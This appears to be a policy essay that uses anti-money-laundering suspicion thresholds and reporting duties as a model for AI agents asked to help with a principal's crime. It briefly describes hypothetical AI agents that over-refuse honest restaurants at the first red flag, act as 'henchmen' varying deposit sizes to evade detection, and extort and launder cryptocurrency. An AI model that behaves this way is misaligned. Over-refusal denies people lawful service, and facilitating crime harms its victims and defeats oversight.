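# When banks must report or refuse: anti-money-laundering rules as a model for AI agents asked to help with crime

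## How banks came to police their customers, and why AI agents raise the same question

Anti-money-laundering law makes banks, and some other businesses that handle money, watch for customers who may be moving the proceeds of crime. A bank must identify its customers, keep records of what they do, report anything that looks suspicious to the state and, in some cases, hold back or refuse a payment. Governments have built up these rules since 1970. People who provide ordinary services often come to think they might be helping a criminal, and the rules address this problem in unusual detail. Developers of AI agents now face the same problem. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending payments or messages, rather than only answering questions. The person or organization it acts for is its principal.

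Suppose a restaurant owner asks a bank to accept $9,500 in cash and send it to a supplier, for the third time that week. US rules have long required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and sums just under that amount are a red flag, meaning a listed warning sign that calls for a closer look but proves nothing. The owner may be depositing drug money in amounts small enough to avoid a report. Or the restaurant may take in about that much every couple of days, and its insurer may refuse to cover more than $10,000 in the safe. Now suppose the owner gives this task to an AI agent with access to the restaurant's books and online banking. The agent arranges the cash courier, records the money as sales revenue and pays the supplier. Neither the bank nor the agent has sold any drugs, but both may be helping the owner move the proceeds. That makes this a question of facilitation,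 which means helping someone else commit a wrong rather than committing it oneself.

### From counting cash to judging customers

Money laundering makes criminal proceeds look lawful and is usually described in three steps. Placement gets the cash into the financial system, for example by mixing it with a restaurant's takings. Layering moves it through a series of accounts, companies or countries until the trail back to the crime is hard to follow. Integration returns it to the criminal with an ordinary explanation, such as a loan or the sale of a building. Banks can be involved in all three steps, but launderers are most exposed to detection during placement, because someone has to bring in the cash.

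The US Congress began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which, despite its name, reduced bank secrecy. It let the Treasury require banks to keep records and report large cash transactions, and the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. Reporting took no judgment, because a teller only had to count the money and fill in a form.

Money laundering did not become a federal crime until the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986. The main offense requires that the money come from one of a list of crimes and that the person handling it know it came from some crime, though not necessarily which one. The person must also have a further purpose or piece of knowledge, such as knowing that the transaction serves to hide the money's source or avoid a reporting rule. The same act made it a crime to split up cash deposits to evade the $10,000 report, so the restaurant owner could be breaking the law by splitting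 deposits for that purpose, even if the cash was earned legally.

In the 1990s US regulators added the suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report from a bank or other regulated business to the government about possible crime. Bank staff now had to form a view of the customer as well as fill in a form. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), set up by the Treasury in 1990. FinCEN is the US financial intelligence unit, the government body that receives and analyzes these reports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026), it received almost 28 million filings in fiscal 2024, counting both cash reports and suspicion reports. Its whole budget for the following year was about $299.5 million, or roughly $11 a filing, so banks have to do most of the scrutiny themselves.

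What banks look for has changed with political priorities. Drug money came first, then terrorist finance after the attacks of September 11, 2001. When Congress overhauled the system in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, its new concerns included shell companies and digital assets. In September 2025 FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told a House subcommittee that banks should be free to spend less effort on low-risk customers, and that the bureau was looking for ways to streamline both kinds of report.

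Other countries have similar rules largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989. Its recommendations call on governments to make laundering a crime and to require customer due diligence, which means establishing who a customer is, who owns it if it is a company, and what the account is for. They also say that banks should have to report promptly when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds come from crime, and should not let the customer know. The recommendations are not a treaty, and FATF promotes compliance by inspecting countries and publishing the results. This has had limited effect in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, FATF criticized the country in 2006 and 2016 over the difficulty of finding out who really owns American companies. Congress passed a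 law requiring companies to disclose their owners at the start of 2021, but in March 2025 FinCEN issued a rule that exempted domestic companies.

The UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 is stricter than the American statute. It covers the proceeds of any crime, while the US offense covers only those of listed crimes, and it applies to anyone involved in an arrangement that they know *or suspect* helps another person keep, use or control criminal property. A teller in Ohio who only suspects that the restaurant's cash is criminal commits no laundering offense by accepting it, though the bank may have to file a report. In Leeds, the same teller would risk up to fourteen years in prison if the cash did turn out to be criminal, unless the suspicion is reported first and the authorities agree to the transaction. The British act also makes it a crime for staff of regulated businesses not to report when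 they have reasonable grounds to suspect laundering, and English courts have had to decide how weak a suspicion can be and still count.

### What the helper knows, and what it can do about it

The difference between Ohio and Leeds lies in how much the helper has to know before the law attaches consequences. The possibilities form a ladder:

| Mental state | Meaning | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | Nothing in the known facts points to crime | A busy restaurant pays in an ordinary day's takings |
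| Reason to suspect | The known facts would make a reasonable person suspect crime, whether or not the bank did | The bank's records show three deposits of $9,500 from a restaurant that is closed for repairs, and nobody has put the two together |
| Suspicion | Someone at the bank actually thinks there may be a crime | The teller notices the pattern and doubts the owner's story |
| Willful blindness | Someone believes a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it | The manager thinks it is drug money and tells the teller not to ask |
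| Knowledge | Someone is aware that the money comes from crime | The owner has told the manager so |
| Intent | Someone wants the crime to succeed | The manager suggests the amounts, for a cut |

Liability in ordinary criminal law starts near the top of the table. In *United States v. Peoni*, a counterfeiting case of 1938, Judge Learned Hand held that an accomplice must want the crime to succeed; foreseeing that a buyer will probably go on to break the law is not enough. Anti-money-laundering rules reach much further down. Willful blindness is placed where it is in the table because courts treat it as knowledge. Reason to suspect is an objective test rather than a state of mind, so a bank can meet it even if none of its employees suspects anything. That makes the test interesting for machines, because it can be applied without settling what goes on inside them. Some rules, including sanctions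 law, impose strict liability, which requires no proof of knowledge, intent or carelessness.

The bank also has a choice of responses. It can proceed, ask for more information (such as the owner's till receipts), report to the state, pause the payment, refuse it, or end the relationship and close the account. A system may combine these responses, mainly in two ways. One is report-and-proceed, where the bank files its report and may still carry out the transaction. The other is consent-before-proceeding, where it must wait for the state to agree or for a deadline to pass.

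The responses can't be neatly ordered from mild to severe and matched to the steps in the table. A question about till receipts takes an honest owner ten minutes to answer and may clear the matter up, whereas a secret report has no visible effect on the owner but leaves no chance to correct a mistake. Asking can also interfere with reporting, because a pointed question may warn a guilty customer that a report is coming. Closing an account can put a restaurant out of business on evidence that would not support a criminal charge. This problem grows when banks end or refuse business with a whole category of customers, a practice called de-risking.

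### When to enlist a gatekeeper

Holding a bank responsible for its customers' crimes needs some justification. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the standard analysis in *Gatekeepers* (1986). He defined gatekeeper liability as liability that falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. A gatekeeper is thus legally obliged to withhold a service that the wrongdoer needs.

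Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, reduces Kraakman's conditions for a suitable gatekeeper to efficacy, cost and incentive. The gatekeeper must be able to spot or stop the misconduct sooner and more cheaply than the police could. It should also already have its own reason to act, so that the state does not spend its savings on policing the gatekeeper.

Banks do well on cost, since they hold the account records anyway. They do less well on efficacy, because a launderer whom one bank turns away can try the next. Huang points out that a bank may even prefer conspicuous checks whose main effect is to send suspect customers to a competitor. Banks are weakest on incentive, because they earn fees on dirty deposits as well as clean ones. This condition only makes sense as a matter of degree, since a bank with every reason to keep criminals out would not need the threat of fines. An AI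 agent working on the restaurant's books would probably have more information than the bank, at very little extra cost. Any incentive would have to belong to the company that builds or runs the agent.

Legislators and courts have not applied any such test evenly. Huang compares three companies that profited from dealings that may have helped terrorists. In May 2023 the US Supreme Court declined to hold Google liable over videos on YouTube. The cement maker Lafarge pleaded guilty to conspiring to support terrorist organizations and paid a $780 million penalty. HSBC paid $85 million for poor monitoring of possible laundering and terrorist financing, and no one had to show that it wanted to help. Huang also distinguishes gatekeepers such as auditors, who must block wrongdoing, from banks, whose main duty is to report it. The banks' role departs from Kraakman's definition, because a US bank that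 files its report and lets the $9,500 through has withheld nothing.

Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels have proposed a similar reporting duty outside banking, for corporate gatekeepers such as lawyers and the investment banks that underwrite share offerings. Gatekeepers would have to tell a regulator as soon as they suspected a client, and would gain immunity in return. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, sees two advantages in a duty that starts at suspicion. It is harder to escape by staying ignorant, and it applies before the gatekeeper has grown too close to the client. But the immunity creates a problem whether it is broad or narrow. An underwriter with broad immunity can stop checking once it has reported. If immunity is narrow, the report becomes evidence that the underwriter had seen warning signs, so it owes more diligence than if it had kept quiet. Tuch still supports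 the proposal, though he thinks gatekeeper liability in general is "difficult if not impossible to justify" to skeptical policymakers, because they would need proof that it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than punishing the wrongdoers alone.

### Law-following AI and the missing threshold

Legal scholars have proposed a related duty for AI agents. In *Law-Following AI* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and treat the law only as a source of risk, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. A henchman handling the restaurant's cash might well vary the size of the deposits, because repeated deposits of $9,500 attract attention.

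Their argument is based on the law of agency. A human agent has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction and cannot escape liability by citing the boss's orders. Fear of prison keeps many human subordinates from breaking the law, but an AI agent has no such fear, so the restraint has to come from its design. They prefer to base that restraint on law rather than the developer's own ethics because legislatures enact laws and courts can settle disputes about them.

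The proposal is narrower than its name suggests. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) mainly have core criminal and constitutional law in mind, and they think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power. They say they have no strong opinions about regulating agents that work for private principals, such as a restaurant owner.

Another difficulty is that an AI agent is not a legal person and currently has no legal duties to break. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) considers two solutions. Legislators could impose duties on AI agents directly, which O'Keefe favors, or courts could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. The second approach is hard to apply to facilitation because the answer depends on which human the court uses for comparison. A bank that takes in cash must report a suspicion,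 but a friend who drives the cash there has no such duty.

In the article, O'Keefe and colleagues offer little on agents that help with a principal's crime rather than commit one themselves. They recognize that agents could take on the computer-based "subtasks" of someone else's crime, such as ordering a drug gang's shipments or transferring its money. They also describe an imaginary agent that extorts $90,000 in cryptocurrency from a teenager and forwards it to its criminal principals through a mixer, a service that obscures where coins came from. A footnote classes the forwarding as money laundering under the 1986 act, so the proposal covers help that is itself a crime. But that agent carried out the extortion, so it had nothing left to find out about the source of the money. The restaurant's agent took no part in any crime that produced the money and does not know where it came from.

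*Law-Following AI* (2025) ends with ten open questions, none of them about facilitation. The pre-publication text included one that came close: whether the First Amendment would allow a ban on agents advising people how to commit crimes, on the theory that such advice amounts to conspiracy or incitement. The published list omits it. The article does ask how an agent should act when it is unsure what the law requires, and suggests that the agent might predict what a court would decide. But in the $9,500 case the law is fairly clear, and the agent instead lacks facts about its principal.

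The ideas about mental states in *Law-Following AI* are also hard to apply to money laundering. As one option, *Law-Following AI* suggests dropping the mental element for AI agents and looking only at the act. An agent would then comply with a law against deceptive business practices if it never made a false statement to get hold of someone's property. This works for false statements because they are harmful whatever the speaker believes. But a payment to a supplier looks the same whether the money is clean or dirty. Without the mental element, the agent would either break the law whenever the money is dirty, even though it often can't tell, or never break it at all.

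Another suggestion is closer to the bankers' standard of "reasonable grounds to suspect". An agent would commit the offense if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have *expected* the harm. This threshold is higher, because a person can reasonably suspect a crime without expecting it. The test also classifies conduct only as lawful or unlawful, so the agent's only options are to proceed or refuse. An agent that proceeds until it expects a crime will launder money for any principal who gives it little information. But if it refuses at the first red flag, it will turn away honest restaurants, an example of over-refusal (refusing lawful and harmless requests).

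Whoever sets a facilitation threshold would have to decide how strong the signs of a principal's crime must be before the agent responds to them, and how it should respond. In the restaurant example, they must decide whether three deposits of $9,500 are enough reason for the agent to ask for the till receipts, and what further evidence it would need before reporting the owner or stopping work.

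## How much suspicion triggers a duty: R v Da Silva and the reporting tests of four legal systems

R v Da Silva is the leading English ruling on how weak a suspicion can be and still count. Mario Da Silva ran the coffee bars at King's Cross station in London and sent staff time sheets to head office, which used them to pay wages. Between 2001 and 2003 he obtained wages for three people who were not working there at the time. The money went into two bank accounts that his wife, Hilda Gondwe Da Silva, operated. A jury acquitted her of joining in the fraud but convicted her of helping him keep the proceeds while "knowing or suspecting" that he had committed a crime, an offense under the Criminal Justice Act 1988. The equivalent offense in the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 also depends on whether the helper "suspects".

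The trial judge had told the jurors that they would probably have to decide what Da Silva suspected rather than what she knew. He read them a dictionary definition that included imagining something "without evidence or on slender evidence", and added that any "inkling or fleeting thought" that the money might be criminal would be enough. Her lawyer appealed against that direction and argued that a suspicion should count only if she had reasonable grounds for it.

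In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal called the argument that suspicion needed reasonable grounds "impossible", because Parliament had written "reasonable grounds to suspect" into another section of the same act and left it out of this one. The court agreed that the words "inkling" and "fleeting thought" could mislead a jury. It held that the defendant had to think there was a "more than fanciful" possibility that her husband had committed a crime or benefited from one. A vague feeling of unease was not enough, but the suspicion did not have to be clear or aimed at specific facts, as it must be in civil cases about willful blindness. If a defendant might have suspected something but honestly dismissed it on further thought, the judge might need to tell the jury that only a settled suspicion counts.

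The judges still upheld Da Silva's conviction. Her defense was that her husband's area manager had asked him to provide a bank account for staff who could not open their own. The only evidence for this came from her husband, whom the jury disbelieved, and she did not testify.

They were not much worried that people would go to prison for baseless suspicions, since prosecutors would rarely bring such a case and juries would rarely convict. That may be right about trials, but bank employees apply the same test to thousands of customers without a prosecutor or jury to reject baseless suspicions.

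### Four wordings

*Da Silva* settles the meaning of "suspicion", which lawmakers have combined with other words in different ways. Britain's duty to report is in section 330 of the UK Parliament's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*. The American rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR). Canada's financial intelligence unit, FINTRAC, publishes guidance on that country's test. The newest wording is in the European Union's *Article 69 Reporting of suspicions* (2024), part of a regulation that will apply directly in every member state from July 2027.

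| System | Wording | Kind of test | Who has to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | "knows or suspects", or "has reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting" | Subjective or objective; either is enough | Anyone in a regulated business who suspects, or who received information that should have made them suspect |
| US | "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" | Subjective or objective; either is enough | A bank, if the transactions add up to at least $5,000 |
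| Canada | "reasonable grounds to suspect" | Objective in its wording, though FINTRAC describes a conclusion that the reporter has actually reached | A regulated business that has grounds it can explain, but not one with only a hunch |
| EU | "knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect" | Subjective or objective; either is enough | A regulated business and, where applicable, its directors and employees, whatever the amount |

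A subjective test depends on what someone actually thought, while an objective test does not. The British wording joins the two with "or", so a bank analyst must report laundering if they suspect it, even if no reasonable colleague would, or if a reasonable colleague would have suspected it, even if they did not. The official explanatory notes to the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* call the objective part a negligence test and justify it by the greater diligence that people should expect of regulated businesses. The maximum sentence for failing to report is five years. Staff who suspected nothing have a defense if their employer never gave them the training that the government prescribes, so the objective part applies mainly to trained staff.

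English judges have not always read "reasonable grounds to suspect" as purely objective. *Anti-money laundering* (2019), a report by the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, traces the change. In *R v Saik* (2006), the House of Lords interpreted the phrase in an older laundering offense as requiring both an actual suspicion and reasonable grounds for it. In *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), a terrorist-financing case, the Supreme Court accepted that reading as legitimate in its context, but held that the phrase is objective in the reporting offenses of the Terrorism Act, which have the same structure as section 330. Section 330 already covers people who suspect, so if "reasonable grounds" also required an actual suspicion, the phrase would not bring anyone else within the section.

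The American rule also has a subjective and an objective route, but the duty falls on the bank rather than on the individual employee. The bank must report if it suspects, or has reason to suspect, one of three things. The first is that the money comes from crime, and the second is that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. The third is that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and here the bank must also know of "no reasonable explanation" after examining the available facts. Only the American text makes the lack of an innocent explanation part of the test.

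In Canada, FINTRAC distinguishes three levels of suspicion. "Simple suspicion" is a gut feeling without facts behind it. It creates no duty to report, though it may be a reason to look at related transactions. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" means that a crime is possible, and that the reporter can point to facts, context and warning signs from which someone with similar training would probably draw the same conclusion. The reporter does not have to verify the facts. "Reasonable grounds to believe", the highest level, requires verified facts that make a crime probable. The police must reach this level before a court will order a bank to hand over records. *Reporting suspicious transactions* (Duhaime, 2019) points out that FINTRAC's guidance is not binding. The statute imposes the duty if "there are" reasonable grounds, which on its face covers a business that overlooked them.

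Under the European Union's article, a bank must assess transactions against all relevant information that it knows or has in its possession, so failing to read its own records is no excuse. A suspicion must rest on features such as the customer's profile, the pattern of payments or the destination of the money. The list ends with "any other circumstance known to" the business, so it excludes very little except a pure hunch. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has until July 2027 to issue guidelines on warning signs. It also opened a consultation in July 2026 on report templates for different types of business, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA consults on draft ITS on the format for reporting suspicions* (2026). Common templates should make reports easier to compare across countries, but banks could still disagree about when to file one.

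### One student account under the four tests

Suppose a student's account normally receives a part-time wage and some money from home. Over two weeks, forty people each pay in $150, for a total of $6,000, and every evening the student sends that day's deposits to an account abroad. The student may be a money mule, someone who lets criminals move stolen money through an account in the mule's own name.

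If an analyst at the bank notices the payments and thinks of this possibility, all four systems require a report, because the analyst actually suspects and the facts would make a trained colleague suspect too. If only thirty people had paid, the total would have been $4,500, and every system except the American one would still have required a report.

The results differ more if nobody at the bank connects the payments. An American or European bank would still be in breach, because its own records gave it reason to suspect, and the wording of the Canadian statute leads to the same result. In Britain, section 330 applies to a person who received the information in the course of business, so an analyst who opened the account and suspected nothing could be prosecuted, but a colleague who never saw it could not.

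Suppose instead that the account has received two ordinary payments of $150 and an employee keeps thinking that the student is a money mule. In Britain the employee must report if they really think the possibility is more than fanciful, even if they can't say why. FINTRAC would call this simple suspicion and expect the employee to look further before reporting. The American rule doesn't apply to a total of $300. The European rule would apply only if the employee could name some circumstance that prompted the thought.

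The analyst might read the references on the forty payments and find that they all mention a trip to Vienna. The student, who is collecting money for a class trip, has forwarded it to a youth hostel there that confirms each bed on payment. An American bank now knows of a reasonable explanation for the unusual activity and has little reason left to think the money is criminal. In Canada, the new context makes the transactions reasonable for this customer. In the EU, the destination and use of the money now count against a suspicion.

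Britain's objective test gives the same result, since a reasonable analyst would no longer be suspicious. Under the subjective test, an analyst who honestly dismisses the suspicion need not report, but one who still thinks there is a real chance that the trip is a cover story must do so, however good the evidence for the trip. A person can think that funds are probably clean and still see a more than fanciful possibility that they are not, so the duty can apply "even if the reporter believes them to be legitimate", as the Proceeds of Crime Lawyers Association told the Law Commission.

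If the classmates had left the reference field blank, the bank would not have known about the trip and would have had to report the same innocent payments. It could ask the student about them, but FINTRAC tells businesses not to request information they would not normally ask for if they believe the question would tip off the client. An answer without documents would also be weaker evidence, because a real mule could claim to be organizing a trip too.

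### The attempt to raise the British threshold

The Law Commission wanted to relieve British staff of the duty to report suspicions they cannot justify. Its *Anti-Money Laundering* (2018), a summary of its consultation paper, proposed that staff should have to report only if they both suspected laundering and had reasonable grounds to suspect it, which was the combined test from *Saik*. Since suspicion is also enough for the laundering offense itself, the commission proposed a matching defense for regulated businesses that had no reasonable grounds to suspect.

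Its main concern was the number of weak reports. British businesses filed 634,113 reports between October 2015 and March 2017, and in 27,471 of these they asked for consent to go ahead with a transaction. The commission blamed part of this volume on defensive reporting, where people file to protect themselves rather than because the facts seem suspicious. An employee who fails to file a required report risks prison, whereas an unnecessary report mostly burdens the customer and the authorities. Employees may overestimate this risk. Kingsley Napley (2021), a law firm, noted that prosecutors had seldom used section 330, though new guidance allowed them to charge people without proof that any laundering had taken place.

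The Law Commission examined 563 requests for consent filed over five days. It found that 482 (85.6%) met the existing *Da Silva* test, but only 295 (52.4%) contained at least one objective ground for the suspicion. One bank had asked for consent to a payment of less than £100 to an ordinary shop in Amsterdam, because the customer might buy lawful items that a drug user could use. In another case, a British professional from an ethnic minority was buying a property with money from their parents' country of origin and had documents to show its source. The reporter asked for consent because they had never dealt with a transaction from that country. Both customers temporarily lost access to their accounts.

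The sample is limited evidence for a higher threshold. It covered only requests for consent, which made up about 4% of all reports, and the commission could judge only what the reporters had written down. The commission concluded that most reporters had left out information they had. If so, a higher threshold might lead them to write more detailed reports rather than submit fewer. The 15% also weakens the case for the proposal, because staff who already report below the legal minimum might continue to do so if Parliament raised it.

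Of the forty respondents on this point, twenty supported the change, eighteen opposed it and two were undecided. American Express thought that requiring reasonable grounds would reduce defensive and low-value reports. The Electronic Money Association expected it to stop banks from reporting customers merely for using cryptocurrency. The commission gave weight to the customers, whom no respondent discussed in answering this question. A barrister had told it that his bank froze his personal and business accounts at Christmas, leaving him with £20 in cash.

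The police were the most worried about losing information. London's Metropolitan Police said they often could not get the intelligence in these reports anywhere else. Two former detective superintendents and the criminologist Mike Levi warned that the change might "turn off the tap" for nearly 5,000 investigators. They thought it was a mistake to apply a standard of evidence to intelligence. The commission accepted that a hunch may turn out to be correct or fit with another bank's hunch. The Law Society of England and Wales objected that customers might sue over suspicions they considered unreasonable. It also doubted that many reporters suspected people for no reason, but the sample suggests otherwise.

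In 2019 the commission decided not to recommend the higher threshold. It still thought the change would improve the quality of reports, but neither side had large-scale evidence of what the police would lose. It recommended official guidance on suspicion and a standard form, followed by more research and a review of the threshold. The barrister Jonathan Fisher complained that the commission had missed "a generational opportunity". Kebbell (2018), in *The Law Commission*, had found higher thresholds "conceptually appealing" but hard to operate.

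In its *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* (2024), the UK government rejected even the review, citing the mixed views of those consulted. It also rejected a legal duty to issue guidance on suspicion, because the National Crime Agency and industry bodies already publish some. It relied mainly on exemptions by value to reduce low-quality requests for consent. Banks can make payments below a set amount from a customer's account without consent, and in January 2023 the government had raised that amount from £250 to £1,000. Legislation later that year added further exemptions.

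These exemptions spare banks some paperwork, but they would not have solved the problems in the commission's examples. The Amsterdam payment was already below the old limit, and the bank asked for consent anyway. The property purchase would have been far above the new limit. The commission was reasonably cautious about changing the threshold, given how little anyone knew. The government's refusal to review the threshold is harder to defend, because the review was meant to follow the research that both sides lacked.

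### Why none of the tests is a percentage

None of the four systems sets a number for how strong a suspicion must be, as the £1,000 limit does for the size of a payment. In Britain, even defining suspicion in words proved too difficult. Of the 36 respondents who told the Law Commission whether Parliament should define it, 27 thought a definition would cause problems.

The "more than fanciful" test in *Da Silva* is hard to express as a percentage because it concerns what a person thought, and few people think about their spouses in percentages. The objective tests depend on reasons as well as likelihood. Suppose that one in ten of a bank's student customers from a certain country had turned out to be money mules. Every new student from that country would then have a 10% probability of being a mule before making a single payment. That probability is more than fanciful, but the bank would have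 no facts about the student's conduct. FINTRAC requires suspicions to be free of bias, and the Law Commission thought that reports based on irrelevant or discriminatory factors could not be justified. FINTRAC's distinction between grounds to suspect and grounds to believe also depends partly on whether someone has verified the facts, which a percentage does not show.

A number would still have real advantages. Two analysts could apply it consistently, and whoever chose it would have to weigh the two possible mistakes openly. Let *C* be the cost of reporting an honest customer, *M* the cost of failing to report a criminal one, and *p* the probability that this customer is a criminal. Reporting does less expected harm than staying silent when

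*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

If missing a criminal is nineteen times as bad as reporting an honest customer, a bank should report when the chance that the customer is a criminal exceeds 1/20, or 5%. Closing an honest customer's account does far more damage than reporting them confidentially. If it were as bad as missing a criminal, the threshold for closure would be 50%. A single level of suspicion is therefore unlikely to suit both responses.

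Suppose the student's bank has 10,000 student accounts, of which 50 belong to mules. The pattern of many small payments in and same-day transfers abroad appears in 40 of the mules' accounts and in 100 honest ones, so a student with this pattern has a 40 in 140 chance of being a mule, or about 29%. Suppose also that payment references and a plausible recipient suggest an innocent purpose in 50 of those 100 honest accounts but in only 2 of the 40 mules' accounts. For a student with such an explanation, the chance falls to 2 in 52, or about 4%. If the threshold for reporting were 5%, the bank would report a student with this pattern only if the explanation were missing.

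A British analyst who accepted the 4% figure might still have to report, because a one in 26 chance is hard to call fanciful. A 5% threshold would therefore narrow the British duty, but a threshold low enough to preserve that duty would require reports on many class trips.

The figure would also depend on the comparison group, since the same pattern might be much weaker evidence among students who regularly send money abroad than among students in general. Criminals who learned what lowers the score could imitate it, for instance by labeling stolen money as payment for a trip, much as depositors keep their cash just under $10,000. A report containing only the 29% figure would give an investigator no lead. A bank could avoid this last problem by using the score to choose which accounts an analyst examines and having the analyst explain the grounds for any report.

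An AI agent's developer could write a percentage into its instructions more easily than a phrase like "more than fanciful". The percentage would be useful only if the agent's estimates were accurate, so that about 5% of the customers it rated at 5% were criminals. Checking that requires knowing how the cases turned out, but the Law Commission found that British law enforcement agencies had no data on when a report was integral to an investigation or led to a prosecution.

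## From red flag to filed report: the US system and its false alarms

No bank has enough staff to read every payment, so US banks screen payments with software and have employees review the alerts. Most alerts concern honest customers. Banks dismiss most alerts, but they and other businesses still file more than four million suspicious activity reports with the government each year, and nobody knows how many of those also concern honest customers.

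### One alert, from software to report

A restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash three times in one week. The bank's software has a rule meant to catch structuring, the legal name for splitting up cash to avoid the $10,000 report. The rule might raise an alert whenever a customer makes three cash deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 within ten days. The bank sets these numbers itself. If it required five deposits instead of three, the rule would miss the restaurant. Requiring only two would give the bank many more businesses to investigate.

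An analyst then compares the deposits with what the owner originally told the bank about the business and with the takings in earlier months. If the restaurant normally takes in about $4,000 a day, a deposit of $9,500 every two or three days is unremarkable, and the analyst closes the alert. If it normally takes in $1,000 a day, the analyst passes the case to an investigator, and a compliance officer decides whether the bank has to report it.

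The deposits total $28,500, well above the $5,000 floor for suspicious activity reports. Bankers have long asked for a higher floor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, studied this idea in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). It found that doubling the floor to $10,000 and also doubling the threshold for cash reports would have reduced suspicious activity reports by only 21% in 2018.

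The bank has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may be a basis for a report, as FinCEN (2025) and four banking regulators restated in answers to common questions. In practice, supervisors usually count from when a reasonably prompt review turns up such facts, rather than from the software's alert. A bank that cannot identify a suspect has up to 60 days in total. If the crime is still going on and needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone the police.

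The form has boxes for names, dates and amounts, followed by a narrative in which the bank explains who did what and why it looks suspicious. A narrative that only describes three deposits just under $10,000 repeats information already in the boxes. If the owner had asked the teller how much cash triggers a report, an investigator would learn of it from the narrative.

Federal law protects the bank and its employees from civil suits over the report, even if the law did not require it. Appeals courts disagree about whether the filer must have acted in good faith. Under the American report-and-proceed system, the bank must keep the report secret from the owner but may accept the next deposit. The legal protection covers only the act of reporting, so a bank that knows the cash is drug money can still commit laundering by handling it, whether or not it has filed. In 2020 a group of news organizations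 published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on leaked suspicious activity reports. Experts told BuzzFeed News that the system had a loophole, because banks could flag payments, process them anyway and profit from them while being "all but immunized from prosecution", which overstates the protection.

The Bank Policy Institute (2024), a trade association of large banks, told FinCEN that each report took its members an average of 21.41 hours. The estimate came from only 15 banks, all with at least $100 billion in assets, and the association was arguing that FinCEN had underestimated the burden. The GAO found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act cost each of 11 banks of different sizes between $14,000 and $21 million in 2018. The three smallest spent about 2% of their operating expenses on compliance, and the three largest spent less than 1%.

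### Warning signs that fit honest customers

Many of the software's rules come from official lists of red flags, such as the long one in the examination manual that US banking supervisors share. One red flag is a customer who receives many small transfers and almost immediately wires most of the money to another city or country. This describes a money mule, but also the student who collected forty payments for a class trip. Another is repeated transfers in large, round amounts. A launderer might move $50,000 at a time between shell companies, but a family might also pay a builder in $50,000 installments. The manual also lists customers who make large transactions without any record of employment, a group that includes retirees and people who have inherited money.

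Banks looking for payments to human smugglers have also treated the lack of a verifiable relationship between sender and recipient as a warning sign, according to GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion*. But a bank would also struggle to verify a relationship when someone pays a deposit to a new landlord or sends money to a friend's sick parent.

Combinations of red flags are more informative than single ones. Few legitimate restaurants deposit $9,500 three times a week while closed for repairs. But each condition a bank adds to a rule also lets through the criminals who do not meet it. If the rule only flags these deposits when the restaurant is closed, it misses a launderer whose restaurant is open.

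### Why most alerts are false

Even a good rule produces mostly false alarms when the crime is rare. Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are criminal. Its software flags 90% of the criminal payments and 2% of the legitimate ones.

- Criminal payments flagged: 90% of 1,000 = 900.
- Honest payments flagged: 2% of 999,000 = 19,980.
- Share of alerts that are criminal: 900 / 20,880, or about 4%.

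So an analyst who opens an alert has a 96% chance of looking at an honest payment, even though the software clears 98% of honest payments and flags 90% of criminal ones. Flagging every criminal payment would raise the share of alerts that involve crime only from about 4% to 4.8%. Cutting the error rate on honest payments from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 31%, but banks usually do this by tightening the criteria for an alert, which makes them miss more criminals.

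About 22 honest payments are flagged for every criminal one, so a bank can reasonably use the alerts to decide which accounts an analyst should review, but not which to close.

### How many alerts become reports, and how many reports anyone uses

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year ending September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Businesses also filed 21.5 million reports on large cash transactions. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars, in *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), also uses FinCEN data but counts only 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for the calendar year. Banks and credit unions filed about 2.19 million of those, and businesses such as casinos and money transmitters filed the rest. The two periods overlap by nine months, so the gap of roughly 700,000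 probably reflects different ways of counting. Neither total includes the alerts that banks dismissed or shows how many reports were about real crimes.

The best-known figures on alerts come from a 2018 Bank Policy Institute survey, summarized in American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering*. Nineteen large banks handled 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Law enforcement agencies followed up on 4% of those reports and on less than 0.5% of the cash reports. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in 2018, Greg Baer put the share of suspicious activity reports with any follow-up at less than 10%.

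The one-in-25 figure is the share of alerts that banks considered worth reporting. The share that involved a crime may be higher or lower, so the match with the 4% in the example above is a coincidence. The figures are also nine years old and come from large banks with an interest in showing that the system wastes their money.

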